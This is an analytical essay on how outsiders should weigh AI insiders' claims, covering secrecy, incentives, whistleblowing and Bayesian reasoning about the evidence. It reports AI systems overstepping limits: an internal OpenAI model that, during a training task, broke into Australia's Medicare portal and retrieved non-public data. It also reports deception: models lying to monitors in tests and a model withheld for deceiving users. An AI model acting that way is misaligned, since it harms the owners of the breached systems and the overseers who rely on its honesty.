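A lab that withholds evidence can usually give a respectable reason, such as trade secrecy. A description of how the lab trained a model could save a rival months of work, and Pachocki thought competitors could learn something useful even from OpenAI's pretraining results. But a rival would learn very little from the number of test runs in which a model lied to its monitor.

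Security is another reason to withhold evidence. If Anthropic had published every software flaw that Mythos Preview found, criminals could have used them before anyone fixed them. That risk was a good reason to withhold the flaws themselves, but not everything about them. Graham could still say that there were tens of thousands, and the company could show a few once they were fixed.

Securities law restricts some statements too. In the United States, a company preparing to sell shares to the public must avoid publicity that looks like an early sales pitch, and a listed company may not give favoured investors important news first. An employee who passes on such news can be liable if somebody trades on it. These rules are a good reason not to drop hints in private, but a weaker reason for a listed company to withhold a result from the public.

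Confidentiality agreements bind employees, and the company can waive them. An employee who says "I'm not allowed to show you" may well be telling the truth, but the company has still chosen to keep the evidence private.

How much an outsider should infer from a company's secrecy depends on what the company is withholding. A company would almost certainly keep a training method secret even if its claim were true, so an outsider should infer almost nothing when it does. It would be much less likely to withhold a bare count of failures in a safety test. It could also show most such results to an outside tester under a confidentiality agreement, so showing them to nobody is harder to excuse.

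### Boasts and alarming results

Before using the disclosure argument, an outsider must know what the speaker wants her to believe. A company that boasts that its unreleased model is far ahead of its rivals wants her to think the model is strong. Proof would help convince her, so if the company offers none and has no good reason for withholding it, she should suspect that the model is less impressive than the company claims.

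When the company runs a safety test, it presumably wants her to think the model is safe. If she knows the company tested the model for deception but published nothing, she should expect a worse result than average. So its silence should make her less impressed by the boast but more worried about the result of the safety test.

An alarming claim from an employee is different because the employee doesn't control the evidence. Almost no employee is allowed to show the data, whatever it contains. With p close to 1, the formula gives a figure close to 50, which is what an outsider would assume if she had heard nothing, so she shouldn't hold the missing proof against the employee. The company's silence is more informative, because the company could release a reassuring result if it had one. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company's spokesperson said that the tests had gone well, which is mild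 evidence in favour of the sources. That evidence would be stronger if companies routinely discussed good results from unreleased models.

Some alarming results can also serve as advertising. A model that can break into almost anything is frightening, but it is also a powerful product, and a company might want people to believe in it for either reason. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 28 September that it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it tended to deceive users deliberately. Few customers want a model that does that, so this disclosure is harder to see as advertising and more credible than a claim of enormous power would be, though it doesn't show that OpenAI discloses all its bad results.

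### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI model broke into a website belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and the government found out in September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. It is an unusually good record of what a company did not disclose.

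The model was internal and lacked the usual safeguards. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given it a training task of using published statistics to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. Early on 19 June, Australian time, after failing to get non-public data from another agency, it found a way into the Medicare statistics portal, where it ran commands and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no sign that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

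OpenAI apparently didn't know about the Medicare incident for most of the next eight weeks. It began to review old training runs only after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and the review covered billions of runs. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. Until about then, the company was in the position of Dye's uninformed manager and had nothing to disclose.

OpenAI had no such excuse for waiting another four weeks after that. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff there saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 23 September and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Mcguirk, 2026, *Australia's prime minister criticizes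 OpenAI over government website security breach*).

OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Smalley and Greig report that the company said it had wanted to investigate and give the government a full account. That reason isn't absurd, because early accounts are often wrong, as the email of 10 September was. The email said that the review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords and keys. The statement Gibson reproduces, from less than three weeks later, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. An outsider who reads "we found no evidence" should ask how much of the search had been completed.

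But four weeks of delay are hard to justify if they didn't produce an accurate account. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, conceded at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). He also said that OpenAI would support a legal duty to report breaches. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same inquiry that Anthropic would have notified the government within days, but nobody can check this. In July, Anthropic had disclosed that its own agents had compromised at least three organisations, which it has not named, according to Smalley and Greig.

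The disclosure argument would not have helped Australians during those weeks, because it works only if people can tell that someone is withholding something, and nobody in Canberra knew there was anything to ask about. OpenAI also decided which incidents were worth reporting. It judged that the model's activity on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's site didn't meet its threshold for disclosure, because the activity looked like ordinary public access. That may be right, but outsiders learn of such a judgement only if the company mentions it.

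Suppose that in late August an OpenAI employee had written online, "Our models have been getting into places they shouldn't, and we haven't told the owners." This would have been true, but the employee could not have proved it without breaking a confidentiality agreement. A reader who ignores whatever she can't verify would have ignored it. She would have done better to treat it as weak evidence, especially since she already knew about Hugging Face.

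### OpenAI's exit terms and the Right to Warn letter

Employees who leave a lab may still not be free to talk. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign an agreement that forbade them from ever criticising the company or mentioning that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, had refused to sign and expected to give up equity that made up most of his family's wealth.

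Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the terms. OpenAI then dropped the terms from its standard paperwork and released most former employees from their promise not to criticise it.

The terms would have misled outsiders even if the company never enforced them. Suppose 200 people have left a company, 40 of them have serious worries about safety, and half of those 40 would speak up if they were free to. Without the agreement, outsiders would hear from 20 critics. If nine in ten of the people who left have signed it, only four of the worried people are free to talk, and two of them do. An outsider who doesn't know about the agreement will conclude that about four former employees are worried, when the true number is 40. The clause that kept the agreement secret caused much of this error, because it stopped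 outsiders from correcting for the people who couldn't talk.

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. Six of the 13 signed anonymously. The letter said that AI companies had substantial non-public information about what their systems could do, how well their safeguards worked and how great the risks were. It said the companies had only weak obligations to share this information with governments and none to share it with the public. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protection didn't help much because it covers illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

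They asked companies to accept four principles. A company would not enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk. It would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. It would let staff discuss such concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets. And it would not retaliate against an employee who discloses confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

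The letter says that private evidence exists and asks for permission to show it, but contains none. An outsider could accept everything in the letter without becoming more confident that AI is dangerous, since the undisclosed information about risk may be reassuring. But the letter does give her a better estimate of p. She now knows that many well-informed people have been unable to speak freely, so she shouldn't take comfort from how few of them have complained.

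### What the whistleblowers knew

Soon after OpenAI released o1, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor argued in the essay *Is AI progress slowing down?* that people overestimate how much more companies know than outsiders, especially about safety. Insiders had long hinted that others would agree with them if they had the same information. But when whistleblowers came forward, the essay says, they "were mostly relying on the same kind of speculation that everyone else does".

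The public record of 2024 gives this some support. The Right to Warn letter didn't describe any test results. The best-known warnings from former employees were forecasts, and outsiders could follow most of the reasoning using published data on computing power and benchmark scores. Someone who had seen a model do something terrible would have had a strong motive to say so, and could have gone to a regulator or a member of Congress.

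However, people who had promised to keep a company's secrets would have sounded much the same whatever they had seen, because to stay within the law they had to base their public case on public facts. Suppose an outsider thinks that a whistleblower with strong private evidence would still have sounded like a speculator 70% of the time, and that one without it always would. The likelihood ratio against private evidence is then 1/0.7, or about 1.4. If the outsider initially gave a 50% chance that the whistleblower had such evidence, that estimate should fall only to 41%. Confidentiality terms therefore weaken the argument of Narayanan and colleagues, who treat the absence of revelations as a sign that there was little to reveal.

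The verdict is also dated, because in 2024 models could do much less by themselves and there was probably less for an employee to see. By late August 2026 some people at OpenAI knew that a model had broken into a government website, and hardly anyone else did. The news came out through the company rather than a whistleblower, but an employee could have known it weeks earlier. The sources in Mills's article likewise describe what models did in tests, rather than speculating about what models might do. Their reports may be wrong or exaggerated, but they aren't things everyone else was already guessing.

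Narayanan and colleagues make an exception in a footnote, where they say that whistleblowers did reveal new information about OpenAI's safety-related processes. OpenAI's exit terms show why insiders are better witnesses on such matters. A former employee can recognise an agreement and describe its terms without being an expert on AI or predicting anything. A reporter can also show the document to the company, which then has to confirm or deny that it is real.

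The exception matters because process is a large part of safety. The Australian government was angriest about how long OpenAI had waited and where it had sent the email. If an employee had said in August "we haven't told them yet," outsiders would have learned something more useful than another estimate of when AI will surpass people.

### Jokes and false leaks

In September 2023 Altman wrote on Reddit that his company had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI) internally. AGI usually means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can. He then edited the comment to say that he was joking. Most readers probably guessed that, and the comment did no obvious harm at the time, but it will make it harder for an employee who later makes the same claim seriously to get people's attention.

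Frequent false warnings make real ones harder to recognise. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 1% chance that a lab has a real emergency in any given month, and a 90% chance that some employee will post a warning if it does. If false warnings appear in only one month out of a hundred, a warning is about 90 times as likely in an emergency as otherwise, and seeing one should raise her credence in an emergency from 1% to 48%. Now suppose that jokes, rumours and marketing produce a similar post in half of all months. She would then see at least one such post 95% of the time in an emergency and 50% of the time otherwise. A post is now only 1.9 times as likely in an emergency, and should raise her credence only to about 2%.

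The employee who posts the true warning may be as honest and well informed in the second case as in the first, but outsiders can't tell that post from the others. Everyone who jokes about a breakthrough or invents a leak therefore makes the next person a little less credible. A company with something to hide would benefit from a steady supply of false leaks, whether or not it started them. Nothing suggests that Altman had this in mind.

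Warnings can still be credible if they have features that jokes and rumours lack. Putting a name to a warning helps because the author has a reputation to lose. Making it in a formal complaint to a regulator also helps, since people rarely joke there and a false statement can be a crime. Detail probably helps most, even without proof, because someone else may have evidence to check it against. For example, OpenAI told Services Australia by email that a model had made the agency's server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting interface. Agency staff had confirmed the vulnerability by 15 September, five days after the email arrived.

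## Incentives behind insiders' claims

When an outsider can't check a claim, it helps to ask what the speaker gains by making it. Narayanan and colleagues think that insiders often gain money. Part of their December 2024 essay, under the heading "Let's stop deferring to insiders", sets out an argument for discounting what insiders say:

1. Insiders are at most a few months ahead of outsiders, which is a minor advantage in a forecast that covers, say, three years.
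2. Insiders have no special skill at forecasting.
3. They have a commercial interest in what people believe about AI, and a record of saying what suits it.
4. So outsiders should stop deferring to insiders' predictions about AI.

In support of the second premise, Narayanan and colleagues say that universities have as much AI expertise as companies do, and that most AI forecasts are crude extrapolations that need little expertise anyway. Business and society also matter at least as much as the technology. Progress on driverless cars, for example, depended partly on how far the public would put up with experiments on its roads. Technical people tend to neglect such things, which makes them overconfident. (Insiders' forecasting records are a separate matter.)

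The first two premises show that an insider's forecast deserves no more weight than a well-informed outsider's, but only the third is a reason to give it less.

The argument is also narrower than its heading, because it concerns predictions, especially about AI's effects on society, rather than what an unreleased model has already done in a test. Someone who wants to dismiss the employees who spoke to Mills can cite the essay's third premise, but the first two hardly apply.

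The essay's example of commercial interest is Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and probably the best-known believer in scaling. This is the idea that AI will keep improving if companies train larger models on more data. While he was at OpenAI, the company needed to raise money, which gave him a reason to promote scaling. By late 2024 he was running Safe Superintelligence, a startup with far less capital than its rivals, and he told Reuters that the age of scaling was over and that everyone was "looking for the next thing". Narayanan and colleagues suggest that he changed his public position because he now had to persuade investors that a small company could compete.

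That may be right, but the news had changed along with Sutskever's interests. At about the same time, three news organisations reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into problems with their next models. An honest believer in scaling might have changed his mind too, so Sutskever's change of line is weak evidence about both his motives and scaling. The reports were better evidence about scaling, because the three companies wanted investors to believe that it still worked.

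### From 67% to 29%

Likelihood ratios show how much a motive should matter. The honest insider whose report raised the outsider's probability that the model could do X from 20% to 67% would report success 80% of the time if the model could do X and 10% of the time if it couldn't. Suppose the speaker is instead an executive who is raising money. The outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that he would report success whatever the test had shown, and a 50% chance that he would behave like the honest insider.

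If the model can do X, the probability that he reports success is now 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. If it can't, the probability is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. The likelihood ratio falls from 8 to about 1.6, and her credence reaches only 29%.

| Chance that he would say it regardless | Likelihood ratio | Her credence after his report |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 67% |
| 10% | 4.3 | 52% |
| 50% | 1.6 | 29% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 21% |
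| 100% | 1 | 20% |

Even a slight suspicion that an insider is ignoring the facts makes his report much weaker evidence. The honest insider's report was strong evidence because he would seldom make it if the claim were false. An insider who ignores the facts even one time in ten would make false reports almost twice as often.

However little she trusts the executive, his motive alone shouldn't lower her credence below the 20% she started with. A known motive weakens a claim, but it doesn't turn the claim into evidence of the opposite. People who say "well, they would say that" often wrongly conclude that the claim is false. Her credence should fall only if the executive is more likely to boast when the boast is untrue, perhaps because a company with a disappointing model needs the publicity more. If he would boast 70% of the time with a disappointing model and 50% of the time with a good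 one, her credence should fall to 15%. But she would need some evidence for this suspicion, which is much more specific than "he has something to sell".

The executive's motive to announce a success also doesn't weaken the evidence from his silence. If he stays silent despite that motive, he must be acting honestly on this occasion, so the outsider's credence in a success should fall to about 5%, as it would if the honest insider stayed silent.

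### Claims against interest

Some claims go against the speaker's interests. Suppose an employee would prefer that the model couldn't do X, because the news would delay its release and reduce the value of his shares. He might say that it can do X only 40% of the time if it can, and 2% of the time if it can't. The likelihood ratio is 20, so his claim raises an outsider's credence that the model can do X from 20% to 83%.

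An insider with a reason to keep quiet is half as likely as the honest insider to report a real success but only a fifth as likely to report a false one, so his report is stronger evidence. If he says nothing, the outsider's credence should fall only to 13%, because he might have kept quiet even about a real success.

These figures assume that having something to lose by speaking makes him more careful as well as more reluctant. If it only halved how often he spoke, he would report success 40% of the time when the claim was true and 5% of the time when it was false. The ratio would still be 8, so he would be no more credible than the honest insider.

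American federal courts apply a similar idea when a witness is unavailable. They allow some secondhand statements that were so contrary to the speaker's interest that a reasonable person would have made them only if they believed them. The rule concerns what the speaker believed, which may be false even if saying it loses them a great deal of money.

### Executives, staff and former staff

Executives have reasons to say that their models are both powerful and under control. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described how the two companies, as they prepared to go public, tried to convince Wall Street that their businesses were growing fast while assuring governments that their models posed no unacceptable risk. Outsiders should discount both messages and pay more attention when an executive admits a fault in the company's own product. In August,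 for example, Axios reported that Sam Altman said OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

A general warning about AI does an executive's company less harm than an admission about its own models, because the warning applies to rivals too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned about AI more than almost anyone in the industry. Yet Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported that Amodei attended a gathering with President Trump in late September without disclosing incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. The company told US officials on 8 October and published a blog post the following evening, a Friday. One official said, "They were hiding the ball." Anthropic said that it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies once its reviews were complete. Whichever account is fairer, a company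 that often warns about AI's dangers may not report its own accidents quickly.

Employees with shares have the same financial interests on a smaller scale. Mills wrote that the control problem could significantly slow the AI boom, which would presumably hurt the shares, so her sources seem to have spoken against their interest. But one anonymous remark hardly affects a share price, and the speaker bears only a tiny part of any loss. The sources may also have wanted to influence an argument at work. Some insiders want to stop training new models, and they have a reason to exaggerate because a worrying article puts pressure on managers who want to continue. But people mostly come to want a halt because something has already worried them.

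Safety staff become more important when their colleagues think AI is dangerous, and their teams might shrink if everyone thought the models were safe. Outsiders should therefore expect them to lean towards alarm, though they also have a reason to say that their own work is going well. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, made a statement in September that fits the first incentive and another that goes against the second. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He also said of superintelligence that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment" and were not clearly on track to have one. The second statement deserves more weight because it is an admission by the person in charge of the work, who is well placed to know whether a plan exists.

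Former employees no longer need to please a manager, but they may want to justify leaving, and some have a new organisation to promote. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct about the danger but insisted that Anthropic was trying its best. One was condemning the company and the other was defending it, so no single motive easily explains why they agreed about the danger. Their agreement still counts for less than two independent reports, because they had worked at the same company and presumably heard many of the same arguments.

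Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement is the clearest case of a former employee accepting a financial cost. OpenAI never took his equity, but his decision is just as informative because he expected to lose the equity when he made it.

Suppose an outsider had thought there was a 50% chance that Kokotajlo would warn about AI whatever he had seen at work, perhaps for the attention. If his refusal persuades her that the chance is only 5%, the likelihood ratio of a warning from him rises from 1.6 to about 5.6, and the warning should raise her credence from 20% to 58% rather than to 29%. Even if she were certain of his sincerity, his warning alone shouldn't take her above 67%, because sincere people can be mistaken. He also gave up the money to be free to criticise OpenAI rather than to make any particular claim, so she can't infer from his decision which of his later statements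 rest on private evidence and which on theory.

### Whether the warnings are advertising

Some people suspect that companies warn about AI in order to sell it, since a frightening product can also be an impressive one. In September 2026, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time, which fits that suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but points out that he was "not worried enough to delay going public".

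If the warnings are meant as advertising, they seem to work poorly. Curi found that lawmakers and White House advisers regard AI leaders as a political liability, partly because of their talk of catastrophe. Senator Bernie Moreno complained to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary". *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei in August for making the public more hostile to AI and worried that this was hurting the industry's business. Amodei replied that he didn't think warnings were the main cause of the hostility. If he is right, the warnings have done him less harm than Baker thinks, so he deserves less credit for making them.

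The companies have also delayed their own training, which they wouldn't have needed to do if they only wanted attention. Kahn reported that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks and kept some of its largest training runs on hold for longer. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by six weeks.

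But OpenAI had just had a serious accident, and a company might pause after one without believing anything very dramatic about the future. Outsiders also can't tell how much OpenAI gave up by slowing the release of Astra. It announced the slowdown in mid-August and released the model in early September, but without knowing the original schedule, they can't tell whether it lost a month of sales or almost none.

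A common objection is that people who believed these warnings would stop building the technology. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, made this objection in September, when he told Anthropic and OpenAI that if they didn't want superintelligence to exist, they could simply agree not to build it (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

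Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names the usual reply in its title. Suppose each of two labs ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as racing while the other slows down, both slowing down, both racing, and slowing down alone. Each lab then does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race, although both would prefer that both slowed down. A sincere executive in this position would keep building and ask the government to slow everybody down, which is roughly what Amodei and Altman have done. But a cynical executive might do the same to look responsible, especially if he thought a law was unlikely. Amodei and Altman's decision to keep building is therefore weak evidence about whether they mean what they say.

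### The Pacing the Frontier letter

Ordinary employees are harder to suspect of advertising. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of frontier labs published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Senior executives were among the first signatories, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). By early August, Willison (2026) was citing a total of 1,324 signatories, including Amodei, Sutskever and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki.

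Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks the letter shows unmistakably that many lab employees expect automated research to speed up soon and are "terrified" of what might happen next. With so many signatures, it is hard to believe that only a few eccentrics are worried. But as Mowshowitz also says, the signers ask for preparations and don't call for a slowdown now. The letter was easy to sign, particularly at Anthropic, where the chief executive had signed it. A signature from someone whose employer opposed the letter would be stronger evidence of that person's convictions.

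The letter is also weak evidence about what the signatories have seen. It describes no test results, and everyone who signed it could have read about Hugging Face in the news. Their interests also differed. Sutskever's company is smaller than the leading labs and might well benefit if they had to slow down.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks instead explains the warnings as an attempt at regulatory capture, in which an industry or its largest companies get the government to write rules that benefit them. According to Kahn, Sacks thinks Anthropic uses fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, which would remove competition from startups and open models. VandeHei and Allen reported that when Amodei outlined possible legislation in November, Sacks said it would impose fixed costs "that big labs can absorb" but makers of small custom models can't.

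Amodei had already answered the general charge in August. He wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down the leading companies and help smaller competitors. He gave the example of SB 53, a California law Anthropic supported, which exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. He also said that the kind of pacing Anthropic wants would limit only the very best models and therefore hurt the leading labs' business.

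Different rules would burden different companies. A speed limit on the best models would affect the few companies that can build them. An audit that costs every company the same would burden small ones more, unless they were exempt. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks objected to a proposed cutoff of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of the computing used to train a model. The leading models use about 10²⁷, a hundred times as much. If he is right about the cutoff, it would reach well beyond the companies at the frontier, which makes this complaint stronger than his complaint about speed limits.

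Even a limit on the pace of AI development might not hurt the leading companies much. Amodei wrote in his September essay that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This seems to conflict with his statement in August that pacing would hurt the frontier labs' business. Perhaps he meant that they would lose ground to challengers but not to each other. Either way, he can't get full credit for arguing against his company's interest, because he also told its rivals that they needn't lose by agreeing.

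Amodei (2026) also says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that customers sometimes respond similarly. The same essay says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Both claims could be true. An outsider who can't tell whether a warning hurts Anthropic more than it helps shouldn't use either the 29% or the 83%, and might treat Amodei roughly as an honest insider, with some allowance for motive.

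OpenAI's lobbying fits poorly with Sacks's explanation. New York State Assembly member Alex Bores accused technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. According to Axios' *Labs are begging*, he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. A company that wanted burdensome rules to crush its competitors would have welcomed those audits. OpenAI's conduct fits better with the suspicion that its warnings commit it to little and that it would rather avoid regulation. Federal law could still serve a large company if it replaced stricter state laws. Curi reported that an Anthropic bill contained such a provision, which the company says it opposes unless the federal rules are rigorous.

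Even if Sacks is right about every one of these rules, that would be a good reason to oppose or rewrite them, but it wouldn't show that the models are safe. Kahn makes a related point that large restaurant chains probably find it easier to comply with food safety rules, yet the public is better off with the rules, and San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. A chain that lobbied for stricter kitchen inspections might be hoping to close the café next door, but you couldn't learn from that motive whether the café's kitchen was clean.

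Regulatory capture also doesn't explain employees' criticism of their own executives. The people who told Mills that management might put profit ahead of safety were not helping their companies win favourable rules, and neither was Coxon.

### Outsiders' motives

Outsiders have interests too, and the same reasoning applies to them. Sacks is a venture capitalist as well as a presidential adviser, and the administration he advises doesn't want American companies to slow down. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the US couldn't pause because "the Chinese won't pause". Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the fears were "becoming a panic", but one would expect him to say that whether or not they were justified. His reassurance deserves about as much skepticism as an executive's boast, but it isn't evidence that things are worse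 than a listener thought.

Karpf doubts that outside evaluators who work inside a lab can stay independent of it. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he predicts that an evaluator who does similar work alongside lab staff for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one. Someone who hopes to be hired has a reason not to antagonise the lab. An evaluator whose organisation depends on donations from people worried about AI may have the opposite incentive, to find cause for concern.

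Academics and journalists seldom have shares at stake, but they do have reputations. A reporter with a scoop has a better story if the sources are frightened. Narayanan and colleagues had long argued in their newsletter that scaling faced serious obstacles, and academics like them gain influence if the public stops deferring to companies. These motives are no reason to reject their essay, because readers can judge most of its reasoning for themselves, including the point that a few months is a small part of three years. Motives matter when we have to take someone's word for something. For the same reason, an insider's commercial interest is no objection to an argument that uses only public facts.

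### Welcome claims

Listeners have incentives as well. It is easy to question a report that embarrasses us and to accept one that proves us right. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, accepted the November staff warnings on the day they appeared, writing in *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking* (2026) that the employees were alarmed "quite possibly with good reason". He allowed that some of the alarm might be public relations, but thought some of it reflected genuine fear.

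The warnings matched what he had been saying for years. On Christmas Day 2022, before GPT-4 came out, he described language models as reckless and hard to control, and he now says this has been true of every model since. He was less interested in Mills's other claim, that the unreleased models are far more powerful than the public ones. He called "powerful" a rather vague word and said the real issue was whether anyone could control the models and whether they could roam the internet.

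There may be good reasons to trust insiders more when they say their models are out of control than when they say the models are powerful. A company gains more from a reputation for powerful models than from one for uncontrollable models, so employees who report a loss of control have less to gain from being believed. But the same sources made both claims, and readers had no test data for either. A critic who accepts only the claim about loss of control needs to explain why the same sources aren't good enough evidence that the models are powerful.

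Marcus can also reasonably end up more confident than other readers without trusting the sources any more than they do. Suppose he already thought it 60% likely that the labs couldn't control their newest models, and gave the report a heavily discounted likelihood ratio of 1.6. He would move to about 71%, while someone who started at 20% and used the same ratio would move to about 29%. His agreement gives third parties little extra reason to believe the report, because he had no private evidence and would probably have found it believable even if it was wrong.

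Readers can check themselves for bias by imagining that the same two dozen anonymous people had told Axios the opposite, that the newest models were surprisingly easy to control. Someone who would have dismissed that as company propaganda but believes the alarming version should be able to explain the difference. That staff lose money by alarming people is a fair but partial explanation. Having always believed the alarming version is a reason to start with a higher credence, but because that belief predates the article, it is not a reason to give the article more weight.

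## How earlier insider claims turned out

Since 2019, several well-known insider claims about unreleased models have become at least partly checkable, which allows a rough test of how much outsiders should trust such claims. The record would support deferring to insiders if most of the claims held up, and heavily discounting what they say if many proved false or inflated, usually in the company's favor.

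### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, and said it would not release the full version because people might misuse it. It released a much smaller version, without the training data or training code. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described a model that could continue almost any opening passage for a page or more. The post, whose seven authors included Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, warned that people could use such models to produce misleading news, impersonate others, and generate abuse, spam and phishing messages in bulk.

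OpenAI was fairly open in the post about the model's limits. It had picked the samples by hand, and said that on familiar topics the model wrote something reasonable about half the time and that it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI also wasn't sure that withholding the model was the right decision. Later that month, the digital-rights group EFF still objected to OpenAI's hinting at dangers without backing them up.

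Outsiders were soon able to check what the model could do. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had built their own copies. The same month, two master's students at Brown University published one. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing and said the two students had never worked on language models before. Their copy performed about as well as the original on most of the tests they ran.

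The claim that GPT-2 wrote convincingly held up. Researchers at Cornell found that 72% of one group of readers judged its news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had chosen which of the model's articles to show, as a real propagandist would. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported that readers rated the model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely more than the 6.72 for the next largest version, which was already public. Withholding the largest model had therefore kept very little additional persuasive power from the public.

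Later evidence gave less support to the warning about misuse. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but after nine months OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It admitted that it couldn't be aware of every threat.

Jack Clark, another of the seven authors, reviewed the episode in *Import AI 375* in June 2024, when he was at Anthropic. He wrote that every misuse on the list had since happened, but mostly with far better models, much later, and with less serious effects than the authors had expected. The most disruptive use of language models had probably been low-grade text that people published to make money, which wasn't on the list. He thought the authors had imagined what an evil OpenAI would do with the technology, when few groups had OpenAI's skills. Misuse spread only once the tools became easy to use.

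Clark also regretted that they had done too few experiments. He thought it helped that they had compared synthetic news articles with real ones. But they had no experiment to support the warning about impersonation, so readers had little reason to trust it. The warning came mostly from imagination, and an outsider who asked for the private evidence behind it would have found hardly any.

Clark recalls that GPT-2's developers foresaw that anyone could build stronger models by making it larger. They were right, and they saw this more clearly than their critics did, but the evidence wasn't secret, because the GPT-2 paper showed that performance rose with model size.

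### Scaling and Orion

For most of 2024, company leaders said that larger models would keep bringing large gains, while outsiders couldn't see how the next models were performing. In November three news organisations reported, from sources inside the labs, that the gains were shrinking. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* summarised their reports. Altman had told OpenAI's staff in May that Orion, a model then in training, would probably be significantly better than the company's last flagship. Employees who had since used or tested Orion said it was better, but by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and perhaps not at all in coding. People inside Google were disappointed with its next Gemini model, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus was late.

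Altman responded on X that "there is no wall". Amodei said in a podcast that scaling would probably continue, and admitted that he was relying on "nothing but inductive inference". His opinion was worth considering because he had helped write the first paper on scaling laws, but he didn't claim that secret results supported it.

Outsiders could check these claims in February 2025, when OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5. It was better than the company's previous general-purpose model, but OpenAI's cheaper reasoning models beat it on standard tests of mathematics and coding. Altman had been too optimistic about a model his own company was training. The employees who leaked the results had described it accurately, and they had little to gain from saying their employer's next product was disappointing.

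Altman's claim that "There is no wall" proved more accurate than the forecast about Orion. Five weeks after he wrote it, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model much stronger than o1, and he presumably knew about o3 at the time. But his claim was so vague that it would have looked right if any method had kept AI improving, whereas the employees had said something definite about one model.

Some outsiders judged the matter well without inside information. In December 2024 Narayanan and colleagues wrote that it was premature to declare scaling dead, since the delays might have ordinary causes, such as technical trouble training a model across several data centres. They also expected rapid short-term gains from letting models reason for longer. Both judgements look sound now, particularly after the jump in OpenAI's pretraining results in 2026.

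### o3's score on FrontierMath

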